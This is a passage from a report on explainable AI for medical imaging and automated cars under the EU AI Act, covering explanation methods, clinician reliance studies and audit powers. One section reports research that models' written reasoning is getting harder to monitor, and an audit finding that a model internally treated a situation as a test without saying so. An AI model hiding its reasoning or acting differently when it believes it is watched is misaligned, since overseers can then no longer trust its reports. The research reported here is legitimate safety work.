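P|S is the set of score patterns that the models in P could produce for the sampled patients, and E|S is the corresponding set for the models in E. The condition requires a nonzero chance that P|S contains a pattern that E|S lacks. If the chance is zero, the explanation hasn't helped the doctor rule out anything about how the model scores other patients.

For example, if the doctor knows that the model is a straight-line formula, one score and one gradient determine the whole formula. But if the formula may also contain wiggles too small to matter in practice, a wiggle at this patient's exact values can turn the gradient in any direction without changing any sampled patient's score. The gradient is still correct, but the doctor can't use it to predict any other score.

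SHAP compares the patient with many others, which makes it look safer, but it does so using artificial patients who combine this patient's values with other people's. If the values are precise measurements, real patients will almost never share one exactly, so a sufficiently complicated model could treat the artificial patients differently from real ones.

The proof for SHAP uses decision trees, which reach a score through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with no limit on the number of questions can match the patient's SHAP values and still give the sampled patients any set of scores. But a tree limited to three questions in a row has at most eight end points, so the SHAP values restrict how it can score other people.

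The table gives the main results. An anchor is an explanation in the form of a rule, such as "patients over 60 with a nodule are flagged".

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient is limited in size and can't change quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
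| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the counterfactual is certain to be the closest |

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so a doctor can't avoid them by collecting more explanations. They also hold when the manufacturer is honest and the software calculates everything exactly.

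It is less certain how much this matters for real products. The theorems cover tables of separate facts, such as age and blood pressure, so they don't directly apply to X-rays or camera images. They also allow for every possible model, whereas training on real data probably produces one that behaves better than the worst case. A trained network's fixed parameters usually limit how fast its score can change, but that limit may be far too loose to help, and the radiologist normally doesn't know it. Günther and colleagues also leave open what a user could learn from many explanations if probable conclusions were enough.

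However, their condition is easy to meet, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model's behaviour only for patients almost identical to this one. They therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

They think post-hoc explanations can be useful, especially for finding faults in a model, because engineers can test what an explanation suggests on new images. But a radiologist with one scan and one coloured patch has to take the explanation on trust.

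### Explanation cards

In October 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards to try to supply the missing information. In their heart-disease example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, which means age lowered the predicted risk. Most patients around that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, while a 53-year-old has a value of about zero. A doctor would naturally conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the same patient at 53.

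That conclusion can be wrong. In one of their cases, the SHAP values for age rose from younger to older patients, but when the team raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. A change in age can also change the SHAP values of other features. For example, the model may treat chest pain during exercise as a risk only for patients of a certain age. The doctor's conclusion is reliable only if the model is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

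To make the card, the software varies the ages of the 50 patients most similar to this one, keeps their other features fixed, and records the largest rise and fall in the prediction. The card displays these limits as dotted lines around the SHAP values. The doctor should use the SHAP values to estimate how age affects the prediction for similar patients only if the lines are close together. A similar card for a loan applicant advises them to increase their savings to 100 Deutschmarks (the model uses old German data) and adds that the advice holds only as long as they don't open a checking account.

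Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help with Article 13 of the AI Act, since the doctor may be a deployer. This is reasonable, because if a manufacturer displays SHAP values, its instructions would hardly be clear and correct without a warning about when the values are misleading. General instructions can't give a different warning for each patient, so the manufacturer would have to build the cards into the software. Günther and colleagues also suggest that a bank could use a card to prepare the explanation it owes a customer under Article 86.

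The cards in their present form wouldn't help with the X-ray tool because they are designed for tabular data. It is also unclear whether busy doctors would read them correctly, since the SHAP card is fairly technical and Günther and colleagues leave that question to future user studies.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Language models can put reasons into words. A version of the X-ray tool could write "irregular nodule, left upper lobe" before it gives a score, and a car's network could write "slowing for cyclist" before the car brakes. A radiologist or driver could understand these phrases immediately.

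A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for those that follow. The X-ray model's description of the nodule can therefore influence the score only if the model writes the description first. A description written after the score may be no more than a plausible justification. Even reasoning written before the score leaves out the calculations that produced each word, and those calculations may already have largely determined the score.

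*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on AI safety, recommends reading models' written reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. It also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working if developers train their models differently. Safety monitoring can be useful even if it catches only some problems, but a radiologist who relies on a model's sentence about a nodule needs that sentence to be true.

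More recent evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that written reasoning is harder to monitor in its GPT-6 Astra model than in GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although its text didn't mention this.

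These results come from general-purpose language models, so they are only indirect evidence about medical and driving systems. There is reason to expect a similar problem, though, because a model trained on radiologists' reports learns what a good report sounds like, whether or not its own score depends on the findings such a report describes.

A manufacturer can test this without understanding the network. It could alter an X-ray to look like an image from a fixed scanner. If the score jumps but the text still mentions only the nodule, the text has left out a cause. For the car, engineers could remove the cyclist from the camera images. If the network still writes "slowing for cyclist", or brakes just as hard, the original sentence was probably not the real explanation. They could also replace the sentence with "road clear" before the network chooses its action. If the car still brakes,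 the written reason had little influence on the braking.

### Research on internal mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a network into parts that people can name and work out how these parts combine to produce an output. If they could do this fully for the X-ray network, it would no longer be opaque.

One obstacle is that a single neuron can contribute to several unrelated features depending on the input. Researchers have partly dealt with this by training a second model that re-expresses the activity of many neurons as a longer list of features, each with a clearer meaning. But the connections between features can still mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that look important but are irrelevant or even harmful to what the network does. These arise because the network fits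 many features into limited space, so two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection. The language model in the study has a single layer, which suggests how far researchers are from reading a large network like a computer program.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than a program trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

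Other tools translate a network's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models for this. One model receives a list of numbers from inside the network and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training adjusts both models to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

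This method produced the finding about Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods and found that the descriptions became more informative during training. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could include something false and still contain enough correct detail for a good reconstruction. An auditor can treat a description as a lead and check it by other means, but a doctor with a patient waiting usually can't.

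Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a different tool, which reads out the concepts that a language model represents in its middle layers. Their improved version discards noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. They present these results as preliminary.

Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the change with an example from Anthropic, where a simple way of adjusting a model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

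Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly aimed to understand the full mechanisms of neural networks, but now focuses more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. It wants to detect unwanted behaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal, and to find its causes. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

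Partial tools could still help an accident investigator. After the end-to-end car's crash with the cyclist, engineers with the camera images could rerun the network and look for internal activity that normally appears when a cyclist is in view. Finding it would show that the information was present, but not that the network used it. To test whether it did, the engineers would have to strengthen or suppress that activity and see whether the braking changed. Even if the braking changed, they would have explained only one part of the decision.

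## Do explanations help users catch a model's mistakes?

Explanations sometimes improve the decisions people make with an AI system, but there is little evidence that they help people notice when the system is wrong. In several experiments, they made users more willing to follow the system even when it was wrong. This matters because Article 14 of the AI Act depends on a person who can interpret an output and override it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that decision support tools leave clinicians responsible for the decision, while the Act deals mainly with providers and deployers and contains little about what clinicians need.

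### Trust, confidence, accuracy and appropriate reliance

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse.

| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Users believe the system will help them | A questionnaire |
| Confidence | Users feel sure of their own decisions | A rating after each case |
| Accuracy | Users make correct decisions | Comparison with the known answer |
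| Appropriate reliance | Users accept right outputs and reject wrong ones | Separate results for right and wrong outputs |

If a tool reads 90 out of 100 X-rays correctly, a radiologist who copies all its answers will be 90% accurate. That may be better than working alone, but the radiologist will catch none of the ten mistakes. High trust and confidence would make such copying more likely. Of these measures, only appropriate reliance shows how well a supervisor does the job that Article 14 assigns.

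Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did and not just by what they said. Twenty of them used novices. Some experiments can't measure appropriate reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so they couldn't test whether participants would reject wrong advice.

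Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates that separate the good and bad effects of advice:

Adoption = cases where the user switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the user was wrong and the AI right

Resistance = cases where the user keeps the right answer / cases where the user was right and the AI wrong

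An ideal supervisor would score 100% on both. An explanation that merely persuades people raises adoption and lowers resistance.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that, in some studies of AI second opinions, clinicians ignoring good advice was a more common and more serious problem than clinicians following bad advice. An explanation that persuades a doctor to accept a correct diagnosis helps the patient, even though it isn't a form of oversight.

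### How far wrong advice misleads specialists

Specialists can follow bad advice even when the evidence against it is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

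The AI was simulated, and a product that made so many errors would be unlikely to reach the market. But a product that is nearly always right might make radiologists less watchful, so the artificial error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem. The result also weakens the assumption that radiologists can check the tool independently by looking at the image, since this is true only if the tool's answer doesn't change what they see.

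### What explanations add to a prediction

The table shows clinicians' average accuracy in four experiments that compared AI predictions with and without explanations. The tasks differed, so accuracy cannot be compared across rows.

| Clinicians | Without AI | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, standard AI | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| The same clinicians, biased AI | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
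| 116 clinicians diagnosing moles (2024) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 76 dermatologists diagnosing moles (2025) | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The first two rows come from a randomised study that Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and their team published in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. All of them saw some predictions from a deliberately biased model, and half also saw heat maps. The biased model cut accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heat maps recovered about two of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't prove that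 heat maps are useless, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the 11.3 points lost.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a more sophisticated kind of explanation, in which the system named features that dermatologists use and marked them on the image. Clinicians diagnosed melanomas and harmless moles first alone, then with the system's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. The explanations raised trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, but the small gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Clinicians also agreed with the system's wrong diagnoses slightly more often, 67.9% of the time, up from 63%, although this too could be chance. They trusted the system equally whether it displayed low or high certainty.

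Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) got a better result in a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, with a significant gain of 2.8 points. They suggest several reasons for the difference: the system was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence after each image. However, the dermatologists always saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed, so practice may account for some of the gain. Twenty of the 76 dermatologists did worse with explanations.

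The neurosurgeons' results come from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review. The predictions helped the neurosurgeons significantly, but the heat maps added no significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

### Written reasons and citations

Written reasons from a language model might help doctors more than heat maps do. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone. Others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

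This is one of the more favorable results for explanations, but part of the gain may come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't. In an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That analysis left out cases where AI support made a larger difference, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

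When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists in the study followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the bare diagnosis, so the reasoning didn't noticeably help them spot those errors. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion in 80% of such cases. The list seems to have made them less open to other diagnoses, although it is meant to do the opposite.

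Citations should be easier to check than reasoning, because a doctor can compare the answer with the source. Chanda and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows how the rate of each kind of change varied with the physicians' judgment of the citations.

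| Physician's judgment | Adoption of right advice | Resistance to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No citation supports the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |
| At least one citation supports it | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Physicians had good reason to look for support in the citations, since the system was right far more often when its citations backed its answer. The danger was in the few cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. Because there were so few, and no group saw the answers without citations, the study can't show that citations caused the errors. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more favorably.

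Newer evidence is therefore more encouraging about average accuracy than about catching errors. Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4, and the citation study used Llama 4 Scout, both much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its explanations might also make the remaining ones more convincing.

### How accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse

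An explanation can raise average accuracy and still make people worse at handling a model's errors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

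With the bare prediction, people's accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. With the written explanation, it rose by 13.4 and fell by 21.1. The overall effect depends on how often the AI is right:

Change in accuracy = a × G − (1 − a) × L

Here a is the share of right predictions, G is the gain when the AI is right and L is the loss when it is wrong. For the written explanation and the bare prediction, this gives:

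Written explanation: (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) = 7.7 points

Bare prediction: (10/12 × 8.6) − (2/12 × 14.6) = 4.7 points

The written explanation looks better on overall accuracy, although it made people more vulnerable to each of the AI's mistakes. If the gains and losses stayed the same for other AI systems, it would look better whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, as almost any product good enough to sell would be. A manufacturer could therefore report truthfully that explanations improve accuracy, but a notified body could not tell from this whether users can catch errors.

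In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians benefited from AI help overall, and wrong advice with a written explanation did not mislead them as it had misled the public. This may be partly because their task was difficult. Without AI, their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases, so they had little accuracy to lose. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says the effect fades sharply with clinical training, though not completely.

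Even a measure of appropriate reliance can hide users' failure to catch mistakes if it combines cases of right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain came mostly from participants accepting right advice more often.

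### What reviews of clinical studies find

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested whether explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, reduced it in two and made no difference in six. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong.

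Explanations had an equally mixed effect on trust, though a fall in trust can be a good sign. In two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after it "explained" incorrect advice, as a supervisor should. Counting positive and negative results doesn't measure the size of the effects, but the mixed results do mean that explanations can't be treated as a safeguard that works regardless of design.

### Explanations for drivers and passengers

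A reason can help a driver understand what an automated car is doing, at least when the reason is correct. Koo and colleagues (*Why did my car just do that?*, 2015) tested drivers in a simulator with automatic braking. Participants drove poorly when they heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") and better when they heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). Those who heard both drove most safely but felt more negative about the experience.

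*Look who's talking now* (Du and colleagues, 2019) also tested the timing of explanations, with 32 people in a simulated automated car. Explanations given before the car acted were associated with higher trust, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. These experiments examined whether people understood and accepted a car's actions. They didn't test whether people would notice a mistaken decision that came with a plausible reason, which is the harder task for someone supervising the end-to-end car.

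Like the pilot warned of a collision, a driver in an emergency has no time for that task. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts to swerve towards a cyclist two seconds before impact, while a voice says "moving left to pass parked van". The car covers about 28 metres in those two seconds, and saying the sentence takes most of that time. A surprised driver usually needs more than a second just to start braking or steering. To react in time, the driver must therefore act on what they see on the road before hearing the full explanation.

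The driver would also have to look for the cyclist to decide whether the reason was good enough, and the reason is irrelevant once the driver has seen the cyclist. If the network fails to respond to the cyclist, the car takes no unusual action, so there is nothing to explain.

The vehicle rules already give drivers time to respond. When a car approved under R157 asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop. That is long enough for a short message about why the driver is needed, such as roadworks ahead. A warning that low sun is degrading the cameras, like the one EASA wants for pilots, could be even more useful.

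### Are the experiments fair to explanations?

Supporters of explanations can reply that researchers have mostly tested bad ones, such as heat maps, some of which misrepresent how the model works. Jabbour says in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that much work remains to develop tools that clinicians can understand. The two melanoma studies support this reply, because the second system showed less information and produced a better result.

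The tasks are also artificial. Most participants have never used the tool, receive a short introduction and judge images without meeting the patient. In the second melanoma study, half the images showed melanomas, a far higher proportion than a dermatologist would normally see. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI. A radiologist who worked with the same tool for a year might learn which of its explanations to distrust.

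Over-reliance on a model could be worse in real work than in experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that users find highly reassuring. Hospital staff often work under time pressure, and participants in an experiment know that someone is checking their answers. Jackson and colleagues found few studies on training, and in those, knowing more about AI either had no effect on decisions or made them worse.

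The argument about the quality of explanations is stronger, but "better" has to mean better at revealing errors. In the melanoma experiment with the public, the written explanations were easier to understand than heat maps but misled people more.

Explanations affect people differently, which makes their effect even harder to predict. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3, but this further reduction was not significant. Some clinicians improved with explanations and others got worse, and neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a link. Still, a manufacturer can't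 assume that an explanation its engineers find clear will help every clinician.

### When explanations do help

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites earlier experiments for the view that explanations are most promising when they make checking an output quicker than accepting it blindly. The difficulty of checking matters even without explanations, because people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review.

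*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives an example in which this seems to have worked. It tested citations that connected a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the analysis behind them. With citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate in one experiment and incorrect claims as less accurate in another. A citation helps less when checking it takes as much expertise as answering the question. These users could compare a claim with the data it described, whereas the physicians had to judge whether a textbook passage applied to a particular patient.

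Explanations of the particular case also seem to work better than general descriptions of a model. Jackson and colleagues found that case-specific explanations improved performance in one study and increased agreement with the AI in another. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations based on image features made radiologists more accurate than comparisons with typical examples did. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence, so asking them about it wouldn't have revealed it.

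The timing of the AI's suggestion is easier to control. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, both the public and the physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own decision. A hospital could therefore hide the X-ray tool's score and coloured patch until the radiologist has recorded a first impression. The tool could still use the score to order the queue.

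A short note such as "irregular nodule, left upper lobe" would then be useful, because the radiologist could look at that spot and accept or reject the finding within seconds. This would help with false alarms and nodules the radiologist had overlooked. It wouldn't help with a cancer that both the radiologist and the tool had missed, because there would be no finding to describe.

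## Can testing, records and audits take the place of explanation?

Testing, records and audits can take the place of explanation when failures are frequent enough to measure and happen under conditions that someone thought to test. They work less well for rare accidents, small groups of patients and faults that nobody suspects. Engineers sometimes need explanation methods to discover what to test. Outsiders also have difficulty checking the evidence because manufacturers and authorities keep much of it confidential.

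### What a clean record proves

Suppose a product completes n trials without a failure, and each trial has the same probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the failure rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and the result is called the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about 3%.

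The rule also works for distances. In June, RDW reported that drivers had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands using Tesla's driver assistance system, without any relevant incidents. The upper limit is therefore 3 relevant incidents per 24 million kilometres, or about one per 8 million.

Deaths are much rarer than that. Suppose human drivers cause 5 deaths per billion kilometres, a round figure chosen for illustration. To show with 95% confidence that a system is no worse, it would have to drive this far without a single death:

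3 / (5 per billion km) = 600 million km

At the pace of the first ten weeks in the Netherlands, that would take nearly five years. A system ten times as deadly as the human drivers in this example would have a 30% chance of driving 24 million kilometres without a death.

Even 600 million kilometres might not be enough. A system exactly as safe as the human drivers would cause three deaths over that distance on average, so it would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death and passing. After one death, the required distance rises to about 950 million kilometres.

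These calculations assume that the risk stays constant, that incidents are independent, and that the test roads and drivers resemble those in later use. They also assume that the software doesn't change, but Tesla changed its software this autumn.

### What counts as an incident

A clean record also depends on what the authority counts. *Netherlands* (2026), Alvarez's brief for the electric-car news site EVwire, reports Tesla's own Dutch figures, which include three collisions over 23.6 million kilometres up to 5 June, all on city and local roads. RDW's 24 million kilometres almost certainly include the same three, so RDW must not have considered them relevant. It may have had good reason, for example if other drivers were at fault, but the public can't tell.

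Tesla calculates that the system is 1.6 times safer than manual driving on these roads. Its manually driven cars had 109 collisions in 152.9 million kilometres. At that rate, they would have had about five in the 7 million kilometres that the system drove there. But a system no safer than manual driving would have three or fewer collisions over that distance about a quarter of the time by chance.

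Tesla also reports 7.3 times less harsh braking with the system. Harsh braking is more frequent than collisions, so it gives more reliable statistics, but an authority then has to assume that less harsh braking means fewer deaths. That assumption may not hold, because a network that fails to detect a cyclist also doesn't brake harshly.

On 1 December, NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that RDW still knew of no relevant incidents that had required it to intervene. The update didn't say how far the cars had driven, so nobody can use it to calculate a new upper limit. It also didn't say how often drivers had to take over. All these figures describe the network and an attentive driver together, so without the number of takeovers they show little about how often the network makes mistakes.

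### Small groups of patients

The same arithmetic limits what a manufacturer can claim about small groups. Suppose the X-ray tool's test set contains 30 cancers on images from portable scanners, and the tool flags all 30. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to 3/30, or 10%, of such cancers.

The tool will miss some cancers on every type of scanner, so a notified body would want to know whether it misses a larger share on portable ones. If the tool misses 10% on fixed scanners and 20% on portable ones, the manufacturer needs about 200 cancers from each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the English trial, about 0.6% of X-rays came from people who turned out to have lung cancer. At that rate, the manufacturer would need about 33,000 portable images to get 200 cancers.

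The manufacturer can save time by selecting known cancers from hospital archives, though these may be easier to spot than the ones radiologists overlooked. It would need even more images to check portable scans of patients who have had lung surgery. It can't do this for every combination of characteristics, so it has to choose which groups to test.

### Faults that tests miss

Choosing the right groups is difficult because a network may rely on a feature nobody thought of. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network uses a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it.

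Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such networks relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease, and looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. The way developers had collected the training images made shortcuts likely. If most images of infected patients come from one source and most of the others from another, a network can do well by recognising the source.

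As with the portable scanner, a test in another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that such tests aren't sufficient. Chest drains are an example. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists them among the features that have misled networks. Doctors use a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that had learned to recognise drains would find many collapsed lungs in almost any hospital but miss the patients who hadn't yet been treated. A separate test on patients without drains would expose the fault, but someone would first have to suspect it.

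Explanation methods can raise that suspicion. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find what the COVID-19 networks relied on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that makes heat maps for many images and sorts the maps into groups. If one group highlights a corner of the image instead of the lungs, the network may be relying on a hospital's marker there, as a pneumonia network mentioned in the study did. Engineers can check the suspicion by covering the marker and running the network again, so the heat maps don't have to be perfectly faithful.

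Some shortcuts are harder to find this way. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning*, recent research shows that networks can also use cues in medical images that people can't see, including traces of a patient's sex, age or race. A heat map might then highlight the whole lung, which would look sensible. Comparing error rates between groups could reveal the resulting errors, provided the manufacturer recorded each patient's group. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) also lists differences in image resolution as a possible shortcut, so replacing a hospital's scanners could lead to errors.

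### What records add

Records allow testing to continue after the sale. If the X-ray tool logs each score and the type of scanner, and the hospital later adds each patient's diagnosis, the hospital can calculate how many cancers the tool missed on each type of scanner. The diagnoses are needed because the log alone doesn't show which low-scoring patients turned out to have cancer.

Article 72 of the AI Act will require manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Hospitals may supply these data, but the article doesn't specify that the data should include later diagnoses. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but under the 2026 amendments it only has to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

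Investigators who want to rerun the network after an accident need the exact software version as well as the original input, so even a complete log is not enough if the manufacturer has retrained the network and kept no copy of the old one. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The X-ray tool's manufacturer would instead report an injury under the MDR, which has a similar rule.

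### What auditors may inspect

Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the high-risk requirements part of the assessment that a medical device already undergoes. It also gives the notified body several powers from Annex VII. Article 74 gives separate powers to market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. The table is based on Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text.

| Who | What they may inspect | Conditions |
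|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Training, validation and test data | Relevant and necessary for its task |
| Notified body | Further evidence and tests | Needed for a proper assessment. It must run its own tests, as appropriate, if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| Notified body | The model, including relevant parameters | Necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and the request gives reasons |
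| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and the same data | Relevant and necessary for its task |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | Necessary, tests and audits based on the provider's material have been exhausted or proved insufficient, and the request gives reasons |

The 2026 amendments kept these conditions and extended the audits. For products in Section A, the notified body must now also assess the provider's quality management system under the AI Act. It can visit the premises where the provider designs and tests the system. It must also carry out periodic audits, and may retest certified systems during them. Notified bodies for these products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin.

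Access to the data may be the most valuable of these powers. *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias*, a legal analysis, says it may help ensure that manufacturers build medical AI on suitable data. An auditor with a table of the COVID-19 training images could have seen, without examining a network, that infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, and could then have asked for a test in which both groups came from the same hospitals.

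Source code reveals less, because for a neural network it mostly describes the structure and training procedure, while what the network has learned is in the parameters. Auditors need the parameters for methods that work backwards through the network or examine its internal activity, but to run the network on altered images they only need to submit images and receive scores.

Restricting access to the model is a reasonable protection against copying, but it can keep a notified body from finding unsuspected shortcuts that tests miss. The body must show that other means are insufficient before it can examine the model, and it has little reason to think they are if the ordinary tests look good. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by running the explanation methods itself and giving the notified body the results and a way to repeat them.

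The amendments also let the Commission's AI Office order companies to explain their AI systems. This power covers certain systems built on general-purpose models and those in very large online platforms and search engines. It generally doesn't cover safety-critical products, because the rules on systems built on general-purpose models exclude products listed in Annex I.

None of these audit powers applies to the car, because it is in Section B.

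The value of an audit also depends on the auditor. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, which gives that body a commercial reason not to be too demanding. National authorities supervise notified bodies to counter this, but a hospital that wants to judge the result for itself needs published evidence.

### What manufacturers publish

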